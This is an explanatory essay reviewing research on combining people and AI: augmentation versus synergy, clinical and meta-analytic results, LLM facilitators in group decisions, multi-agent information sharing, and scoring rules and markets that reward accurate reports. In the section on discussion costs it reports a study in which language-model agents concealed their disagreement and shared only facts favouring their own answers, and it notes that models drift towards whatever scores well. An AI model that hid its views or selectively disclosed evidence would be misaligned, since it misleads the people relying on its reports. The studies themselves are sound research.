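# Designing combinations of people and AI: information sharing, common classifications, incentives, culture and protection against systematic error

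## What combining people and AI involves, and how success is measured

In a human-AI combination, people and AI systems both contribute to one judgement or product. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a council may use software to sort residents' letters before officials answer them. Computer scientists, psychologists, economists and management researchers study these combinations, mostly to find out whether they give better answers than the people or the AI would alone, and which design features affect the result.

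Geoff Mulgan, who ran the British innovation foundation Nesta from 2011 to 2019, complained in Nesta's *Intelligence as an outcome not an input* that technologists start with a tool and look for problems, when it is usually more productive to start with a need and look for tools. On this view, a hospital or ministry is intelligent if it gets good results, regardless of how sophisticated its algorithms are. Improving one element can make the whole worse. Mulgan's example was Facebook, which he thought had badly damaged democracy by optimising for clicks.

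Mulgan concluded that anyone serious about designing intelligence has to design hybrids of people and machines, because good results take observation, memory, creativity and judgement as well as prediction. These hybrids need a good algorithm, ways to encourage people to share the right ideas and information, agreed sets of categories, incentives, a suitable culture, and defences against bias and systematic error. He found "surprisingly little codified method" for any of this, and people who claimed to do such design went silent when he asked them to share their methods.

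The essay is undated, but Mulgan wrote it while he was head of a foundation that he left in 2019. It was therefore written before large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose) became everyday tools.

Some of Mulgan's account is now dated. He thought AI offered very little to nuanced judgement under uncertainty. Diagnosing a patient from a written case requires that kind of judgement, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. Mulgan also thought AI could play only a small role in finding new categories when the old ones fail, and that no AI could design a new system of thinking. That now looks too strong. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used generative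 AI to help build a research review. AI agents now carry out every stage of the review, from finding papers to calculating the results, although the researchers set the protocol themselves.

The complaint about method has held up better. Nesta partly answered it in March 2020 with *The Future of Minds and Machines*, which sets out a framework for combining AI with large groups of people. It calls the framework "emerging" and draws it largely from existing projects, so it falls short of a tested procedure. In slides from December 2025, which the British government blog Public Policy Design (2026) published, Mulgan still listed the design of new combinations among the things governments needed to get better results from AI.

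### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a combination of people and AI has succeeded depends on what it is compared with. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the people alone (C > H), and synergy means that it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone (C > max(H, A)), where H, A and C are the performance of the people, the AI and the combination.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The combination achieved augmentation, because it beat people alone by 14 percentage points, but not synergy, because it fell 4 points short of the AI alone. A manager who compared the combination only with unaided staff would report a success and miss that the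 AI was more accurate by itself.

The researchers originally called augmentation "weak synergy". A referee, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, pointed out that this term could also describe Google, Word or Photoshop, which help a person without the person helping them, and suggested "augmentation" instead. Some papers still report "synergy" when the combination outperforms only the person working alone.

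### Three ways to arrange the work

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024 worked this way. The result then depends on how well the person judges when to take the advice. People can misjudge this in several ways, including automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

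Alternatively, the person and the AI judge separately and a rule pools their answers. Numerical answers may be averaged. For yes-or-no questions, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes a sceptical rule, which declares a disease present only if both judges think so, and an alert rule, which declares it present if either does. The sceptical rule reduces false alarms, which helps when the disease is rare, while the alert rule suits common conditions. Researchers have similarly pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models.

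The designer can also divide the work, so that each case, or each part of a case, goes to one partner. In a 2023 image-sorting experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, a model learned both to classify pictures and to predict how people would classify them. The model classified the pictures on which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for people, and people classified the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Dividing the work does not always improve results, however. When Lai and colleagues had people edit summaries drafted by an AI, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people reached without AI.

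Suppose a person and an AI judge the same case, and whenever they agree, the final answer is the one they agree on. The combination then differs from the AI only when the two disagree and the person's answer is chosen, so it beats the AI exactly when those departures are right more often than wrong. Likewise, it beats the person exactly when departures from the person's answer are right more often than wrong. Synergy requires the combination to beat both. This does not imply that a more accurate AI makes synergy more likely, and a very accurate one leaves fewer errors to correct.

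Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | no |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 73% | 83% | 78% | no |
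| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | no |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | yes |

In the knee scans, for example, radiologists kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times. They were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer. Synergy appeared only in the three tasks where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. However, the sample is small, and five of the seven tasks used a simulated AI.

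### Noise and systematic error

Combining judgements can also help by cancelling mistakes, and here the kind of mistake matters a great deal. Noise is error that scatters in different directions and shrinks when independent judgements are averaged. Systematic error, or bias, leans the same way across cases or judges and survives averaging. (Bias in this sense need not involve prejudice against anyone. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has it.)

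Write e for the error of an estimate, meaning the estimate minus the truth, and b for the average error, which is the bias. Each error is then b plus a deviation from b. Squaring gives b², the squared deviation, and a cross term, 2b times the deviation. Over many estimates the deviations average to zero, so the cross term vanishes and leaves

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance is the average squared deviation, a measure of the noise.

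If a planner's estimates of repair time are six days too short on average, with a variance of 64 (a standard deviation of eight days), their mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. Averaging the estimates of four such planners, who have the same bias but whose estimates vary independently, reduces the variance to 64/4 = 16 and the mean squared error to 52. With a hundred planners the error is 36.64, and adding more can't bring it below 36, the square of the shared bias.

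In the next example, a single planner works with an AI whose estimates have a variance of only 16 but are off by six days on average. Alone, the AI has a mean squared error of 36 + 16 = 52. If the random variations in their estimates are independent, a simple average of the two has a variance of (64 + 16)/4 = 20. If the AI overestimates by six days, its bias cancels the planner's and the mean squared error of the average is 20, far lower than either achieves alone. If the AI underestimates by six days, as the planner does, the error is 56. This is still augmentation, because the planner's error alone is 100, but it is slightly worse than the AI alone. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes only from how its errors relate to the planner's.

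Shared noise does similar damage. If the two sets of deviations have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 28 instead of 20. This seems to be a serious obstacle on real forecasting questions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and model errors must relate for the combination to help, and reports that current models do not naturally meet them. Prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's had limited effect.

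### What the experiments found

The standard reference on how well people and AI perform together is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pooled other researchers' experiments. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so they yielded 370 effect sizes in total.

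To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, combinations of people and AI scored well above people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation. They showed no synergy on average, because they scored below the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

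Results varied widely around the average. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, the effect against the better partner was −0.27. In creation tasks such as writing, it was +0.19. That gain was based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results differed more according to which partner was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The team behind the fake-review experiment also ran the same design on photographs of birds, where people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

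Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. This fits the bird and hotel figures and the clinical table above, but it is a hypothesis they proposed after seeing the results. The experiments didn't randomly assign whether the person or the AI was better at the task.

The meta-analysis offers little evidence on Mulgan's list, because the experiments rarely tested the items on it. The researchers coded each experiment for features such as the type of data, the type of AI, and whether participants saw an explanation or a confidence level (neither made a detectable difference), but not for incentives or workplace norms. The paper mentions differences in how studies paid for performance as a source of noise in the data, and suggests common guidelines on payment for future experiments. Even the division of labour, one of the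 simplest organisational choices, was set in advance in just 3 experiments. Their average effect against the better partner was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. The negative headline result therefore describes one narrow design, in which a person decides after seeing advice, much more than it describes combinations in general.

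The pooled result also describes old technology. The AI was often a simple statistical model, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes came from simulated AI rather than a working system. Two of Mulgan's complaints, about missing designs and missing methods, could both be true even if the pooled result is uninformative about language models.

Vaccaro and colleagues have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. As of 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and on those the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by more than before (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Division of labour was associated with better results on both measures this time. Explanations from the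 AI were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers treat these patterns as leads for future experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

The new figures warrant a little caution. AI agents did the searching and data extraction. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions in a sample of 30 papers and 83% of the full-text decisions in another, but people checked only a small part of the work. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the systems it covers must be well behind those now in use. Still, the pattern appears in two nearly separate bodies of research on quite different kinds of AI, so it is unlikely to be specific to one generation of software.

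Clinical research shows a similar pattern. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a review of doctors working with language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in studies testing doctors alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination did not always outperform AI alone.

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 71%, and people talking with it did better than either. The paper's headline gains, 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with a much weaker model, are relative to people working alone, so they show augmentation in the sense used here. The comparison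 with GPT-4o's own score shows synergy. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which copying its answers would not explain.

Riedl and Weidmann then ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which people saw the AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply. People with advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested this kind of one-way advice. The data don't show whether dialogue would still add anything with a current model, which would get far more of these questions right by itself.

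### The main objection

The 2024 medical trial gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the doctors without it, a difference well within chance. The model alone did far better than both groups, so nearly all of its advantage was lost when doctors used it. Many people will conclude from results like these that designing combinations is a waste of effort, and that the AI should decide alone if it is already the stronger partner and improves every year.

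*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) puts the objection into mathematical form. In its model, the benefit of showing someone an AI's advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The penalty studied comes from counting evidence twice. For example, a doctor who has already weighed a blood test takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, although the AI's opinion rests partly on the same test. If the person and the AI draw on mostly different facts, the combination performs best at first and the AI alone overtakes it later. If they draw on mostly the same facts, the combination is never best, and the right policy switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In both cases, the AI alone eventually performs best if AI keeps improving and people get no better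 at using it.

That "if" matters. In the same model, someone who used both sources perfectly could never do worse than the AI alone, because they could always ignore the person's information. They would do better whenever the person knew something useful that the AI did not. The combination fails because of the penalty, which the design of combinations is meant to reduce. The disagreement is therefore about two measurable quantities: how much people still know that the AI lacks, and how much of that knowledge a realistic procedure can extract without worsening the AI's performance.

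Another reply came from a referee for the 2024 meta-analysis, who argued in the file that Nature Human Behaviour published that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about unusual cases, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Average accuracy hardly registers such rare errors. This seems a fair criticism of the measure, and Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending scores that weight each error by how serious its consequences are. But the argument is an incomplete defence of human oversight, because it assumes that people catch the rare errors. The radiologists who overruled the AI on knee scans were wrong more often than right, and we can't assume they would do better on the strangest cases.

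The objection also applies more to some of Mulgan's requirements than to others. Full automation would remove the need to teach staff when to trust advice, but organisations would still need to get accurate information from the people who hold it and notice when a system makes the same mistake in every case. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro advises running randomised experiments for each job to compare people, AI and the combination, since organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work. An experiment that doesn't test the AI alone can show that its advice helps people, but not whether the combination does better than the AI would without them.

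## Getting groups to pool what each member knows

A group can hold every fact it needs and still decide badly, because no member has seen them all together. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US agencies that each held clues to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that resistance to sharing information was the biggest obstacle to connecting the clues.

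The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test of this problem in 1985. In their hidden profile task, a group chooses among a few options. All members share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining its members' private facts.

Córdova and colleagues used a version in which three people choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate is rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone sees four of the attributes, such as publications, and each member also sees two that the others don't, such as teaching and mentorship. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member can see.

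| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member initially favours a different candidate, and the four shared attributes alone favour C. Member 2 begins with three exceptional ratings for B and one for A. To see that A is best, Member 2 has to learn two facts from Member 1 and one from Member 3. Many hidden profile tasks are harder because everyone's facts favour the same wrong option.

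Discussion helps groups choose correctly, but usually not as often as people who have all the facts. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave groups of people three hidden profile tasks. Before discussion, 12.5% of people chose correctly, and afterward 38.5% did, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start.

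Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone knows, partly because more people can bring them up. Suppose each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In a group of five, the chance for a fact everyone knows rises to 83%, so larger groups favour shared facts even more.

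People's preferences make this worse. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* that people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already like. Córdova and colleagues cite experiments in which people also discounted facts that went against their first choice, and found a fact more persuasive when someone else confirmed it, which can't happen when only one member knows the fact. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that, across 65 studies, groups discussed substantially more shared than private information and solved hidden profiles far less often than groups with complete information.

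All this happens even when everyone wants the right answer. When some members gain by keeping facts to themselves or are afraid to speak up, the group may need other remedies, such as paying for truthful reports.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

A good facilitator can draw out quiet members and slow down a hasty agreement. But professional facilitators in the US typically advertise fees of $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to Alsobay and colleagues, so most meetings go without one. Several research teams have therefore tried using language models as facilitators.

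Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online and randomly assigned them to 138 three-person groups, with 46 groups in each of three conditions. In the first condition, groups had no facilitator; in the second, each member had a facilitator that sent private messages; and in the third, a single facilitator wrote to the whole group. The groups chatted by text for at least five minutes, and then each member voted separately. Everyone in a group earned a bonus if all three chose the best candidate.

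The facilitator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, knew nothing about the candidates' ratings except what members wrote in the chat. It could do three things:

- summarise the discussion, to help members keep track of many attributes
- nudge a member who had contributed little
- play devil's advocate by making the case for another candidate when agreement came quickly.

The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, the model scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. The score for a nudge, for example, went up if someone had been silent for the last eight to ten lines and down if the facilitator had nudged recently. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If anyone posted in the chat while the model was writing, the system discarded the message and started over.

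Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached the correct decision. With each of the two kinds of facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.009 with the two facilitated conditions combined), but with so few groups, its true size is quite uncertain.

The effect on information sharing was smaller. Groups without a facilitator disclosed an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, while groups with a group-wide facilitator disclosed 2.3. Groups with private facilitators disclosed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they repeated shared facts only about half as often, after adjusting for how much they said.

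### How much of the gain was easier agreement

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. If two chose A and one chose C, the group failed. A facilitator could therefore raise the score by helping members agree, even if it did nothing for their information. Facilitated groups did send nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement, and they were far more likely to vote unanimously. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimity imply these counts:

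| Condition | All three right | All three agreed on a wrong candidate | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Group-wide facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

The share of groups that were unanimous rose from 50% to 82%, but the share of unanimous groups that were right rose only from 65% to 69%. Had that second share stayed at 65%, 53% of all groups would have been correct. By this calculation, the rise in unanimity accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained in the share of correct groups. This does not prove that agreement caused the gain, since a group with all the facts in view will also agree more easily.

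A second check also suggests that more disclosure explains only a small part of the result, though some of the numbers behind it are tiny. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to conclude that A was best. All three members had in 15 groups without a facilitator, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a group-wide one. If the groups with a group-wide facilitator had kept their better information but turned it into correct votes only as often as unfacilitated groups did, about 17 of them would have been correct, rather than the actual 26. The same calculation for private facilitators gives about 15, which is no gain.

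The experiment can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The facilitator may have helped people use the facts they had, since it was instructed to summarise by listing how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, and that count determines the right answer. Or it may simply have moved groups towards a common answer, right or wrong. More groups agreed on a wrong candidate with a facilitator than without one, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

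The unanimous votes alone don't show that facilitation would help a committee that decides by majority. Under majority rule, the unfacilitated groups could have scored anywhere from 15 to 38, and the groups with a group-wide facilitator anywhere from 26 to 34, depending on how the split groups divided. A count of majority votes would help show whether facilitation improves majority decisions. For a panel that has to agree before it can act, the gain is useful whatever produced it.

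The facilitator also had an advantage it would lack in most real meetings, such as those of a hiring committee. The instructions for its group-wide version listed which attributes each member had private information about, though not the ratings themselves.

### An earlier experiment that found no gain

In a larger experiment, first released in 2025, Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose one of three cities to host a sporting event. The 30 facts about the cities together favoured Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had another participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator, sending a message every 90 seconds.

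Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and every member added something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without help. But decisions did not improve. Groups without help chose Eldoron 31% of the time, compared with 21% for groups given the reminder, 30% for those with a human facilitator and 23% for those with GPT-4o. These differences could easily be due to chance.

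Missing facts were only part of the problem. Alsobay and colleagues calculated what each group would have chosen if it had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned. Groups without help would have picked Eldoron 60% of the time, about twice as often as they did. Points for or against Myloria, which everyone initially favoured, were linked nearly twice as strongly to the final choice as points about Eldoron.

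The scoring also differed from that of the hiring experiment, which may matter a lot. Alsobay and colleagues scored each group on the decision that most of its members reported, and in 254 of the 281 groups all members reported the same decision. A facilitator that made agreement easier could therefore hardly have raised the score. This fits the view that agreement drove much of the gain in the hiring task, but the experiments differ in other ways too. In the city task, nobody began with the right answer, and GPT-4o was an older model that worked to a timer and did not play devil's advocate.

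Participants' opinions are a poor guide to which design works. They rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for drawing out and summarising information, but neither improved decisions. In the hiring experiment, they preferred the group-wide facilitator to the private ones on seven of eight questions, but accuracy was the same with both. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) also warns that user satisfaction can be a poor proxy for performance.

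### Groups made of AI models

The same problem arises when AI agents with different documents or tools work together. Li and colleagues ran their three tasks with groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agents answered correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when each agent had all the facts. They then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups with divided information averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single models with complete information.

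In one task, the agents had to choose a place of refuge. The facts they all knew made two towns look attractive. One agent also knew that the river was just below the bridge to the first town, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Each fact is easy to overlook until someone connects it to the other. Weaker models often agreed on a town before any agent mentioned the private facts.

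The models used information well once it was shared. When every agent had to disclose everything in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. A less strict procedure raised it to 80%. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence and voted after two rounds. Simply telling the agents to share all their information worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy on the original three tasks.

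GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the best current ones are much better at asking teammates for information. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in November 2026. In the information-sharing tests, the model has to ask a scripted teammate for the deciding fact, which the teammate does not realise is important. Flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, ranging from 74% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 94% for Gemini 4 Argon. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 30%. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so the failures came from teamwork. In most failures, the model gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

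AI agents do a good deal worse when the information they need is divided among a team. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks built from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. Success fell by 22.9 percentage points when the key facts were divided among several agents, and by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find those facts in documents. In *Sanzaru* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90% of bomb-defusal puzzles when one agent had all the information, and 41% when the information was divided among a team of three.

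Some of the loss comes from how agents question each other. In Park and colleagues' financial tasks, a coordinating agent often asked another agent such a specific question that the second agent reported only part of its information. This did the most damage when one agent held nearly all the facts. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed that extra damage.

Sharing more can also hurt a group's performance. In a set of tax problems, some agents had documents that contained none of the key facts, but they sent messages anyway. Teams succeeded 21% of the time. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages before the final decision and changed nothing else, the success rate rose to 69%.

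Models, like people, can also give a fact too much weight because many agents hold it. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave four models complete lists of facts, with labels showing which agents held each one. The researchers had assigned the facts to the agents, so the number of agents holding a fact did not indicate its importance. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in the classic kind of hidden profile. All four models were small or mid-range, and the strongest models may be less easily swayed. A designer can remove such labels or force full disclosure among AI agents with almost no effort, but cannot do this with a committee of people.

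### What discussion costs

Discussion spreads facts, but it also makes people's opinions less independent, so averaging them cancels less noise. The four planners from the earlier example had a mean squared error of 52 when their estimates were independent. Suppose they talk first, and the random parts of their errors then have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average rises from 16 to 64 × (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 40, and the mean squared error rises to 76. To bring it below 52 again, the facts they exchange would have to cut their shared bias from six days to less than about three and a half.

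*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments with people in which seeing others' answers narrowed the range of opinion, increased the group's error and made people overconfident. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups that started with a stronger shared bias made larger errors later, and their members also gave more weight to one another's opinions.

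Discussion can still rescue a group whose majority is wrong, provided that the minority speaks up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when this happens among AI agents. Let c be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the chance that it then adopts that answer privately as well. Let γ be the net rate at which hearing open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the number of agents who are privately right changes each round by a factor of

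1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows when this is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the group settles on the wrong answer.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this on nine language models, comparing what each agent told the group with its answer to a separate private query. As the theory predicts, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit, and it helped more when agents were told to answer honestly. Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they were quicker to adopt the majority's view and tended to disclose only the facts that supported their own answer.

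A group can keep some of the benefit of independence by letting members work separately before they talk. Hemmatian and colleagues describe research in which networks that started sparse and gradually added connections could outperform any fixed network, because members explored on their own first and pooled their findings later.

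## Rewarding accurate reports from people and AI

Having people work separately before they talk only helps if they report what they think, and they often have reasons not to. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast will tend to forecast low. An online worker who earns a few pence per answer can click at random or paste the question into a chatbot. Payment can correct this, although many natural ways of paying for accuracy reward something else. AI models have a similar problem, because training pushes them towards whatever gets a high score.

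### Questions whose answers become known

Suppose a hospital asks a nurse how likely a patient is to return within 30 days, and the nurse's honest estimate is 70%. After the 30 days, the hospital might penalize the nurse by the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a return as 1 and no return as 0. A forecast of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the patient returns and by 0.7 if not, so the nurse expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 1.0 is off by 0 or by 1, for an expected penalty of 0.30, so the nurse does better by pretending to be certain.

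Squaring the distance removes the problem. This gives the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If p is the forecaster's belief and r is the report, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r = p. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

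The term p(1 − p) gets smaller as beliefs move towards 0 or 1, so the score also rewards people for finding things out. Suppose a nurse who has not read a patient's file would report 0.5, and reading it would move that estimate to either 0.9 or 0.1. Reading the file would then cut the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09. If the hospital pays £100 minus £100 times the loss, reading the file raises the nurse's expected pay by £16, whereas a flat fee would be the same either way.

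However, the incentive is weak for small misreports. Someone who believes 0.7 but reports 0.8 loses an expected 0.01, or £1 in this example, and almost any outside interest in the answer would outweigh that. Contests are worse because they can reward misreporting. Suppose two nurses both believe a patient has a 0.7 chance of returning, and only the better score wins a prize. If one reports 0.7, the other can report 0.71 and win whenever the patient returns, which gives a 70% chance of the prize instead of an even one. An employer who scores forecasts properly but rewards only the top scorers therefore removes the scoring rule's incentive to report accurately.

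Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A Brier loss can't exceed 1, but a forecaster who gave a 1% chance to an event that then occurs scores ln 0.01, or about −4.6, and one who gave it a 0% chance has an infinite loss.

### How a prediction market pays for information

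In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, say £1, if an event happens. A trader who believes the event has a 70% chance of happening expects to make 10p by buying the contract at 60p. Buying pushes the price up, so people who know something move the price towards their own belief and profit if they are right.

Traders in a prediction market need somebody to trade with, and most questions attract few traders. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule gets around this with an automatic dealer that always quotes a price. Each trader in effect replaces the market's current forecast with a new one, and receives the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores, multiplied by a stake. With a stake of £100, moving the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about £34, if the event happens, and loses about £51 if it doesn't.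 A trader who believes the probability is 70% expects a profit of about £8.

Each payment starts from the previous forecast, so the steps in between cancel when the sponsor adds up the payments. The sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, which can't cost more than £69 here, however many people trade. Someone who only repeats what is already in the price earns nothing.

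Averaging forecasts does not influence what people try to find out. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI forecasters, arguing that a market can influence which forecasts are worth producing, while an average only combines the ones it receives. They also describe cases where markets reward the wrong thing. A trader can profit by trading on news slightly before everyone else hears it, which is of little use to others, and some contracts give traders a reason to cause the event being predicted.

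When AI supplies the evidence, it matters a lot what exactly the sponsor pays for. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in up to 60 contracts on the release of datasets, with a monitor that gathered evidence. Paying the monitor for each report flooded the record with repeats. An average of 2.22 contracts per simulated world then settled wrongly, compared with 0.80 when the monitor earned money only for new evidence, and the number rose in 34 of 40 worlds. They recommend counting agreement among copies of one AI agent as a single source. (AI traders built on the same model can also fail together, whatever the monitor earns.)

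The payment rule also affected how much people gained from having a better AI. In six simulated worlds where Anthropic's Claude models read the news, people with the stronger model earned 12.5 more per run than people with the weaker one when the sponsor paid for new evidence. When the sponsor paid per report, the gap was 2.9, less than its margin of error. Because there were so few worlds and Chen and colleagues are arguing for a research programme, this is more an illustration than an estimate.

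### Questions with no answer to check against

Many judgements can never be checked against a true answer. These include labels that AI developers collect to train their models, such as whether a comment was hateful or which of two chatbot replies was nicer to read.

If a requester pays workers for agreeing with each other, they can all answer "yes" to everything and collect full pay. Peer prediction methods are designed to avoid this by scoring reports on their statistical relation to other people's reports. According to *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Their version required the requester to know in advance how workers' answers were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh removed that requirement in 2013 by having each worker answer several questions.

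With several questions, the requester can measure how often two workers agree on the same question and subtract how often their answers to different questions match, such as one worker's answer to question 5 and the other's to question 12. Two workers who say "yes" to everything agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero. Honest workers score above zero because both are responding to what is in each question, so they agree more often on the same question than on different ones.

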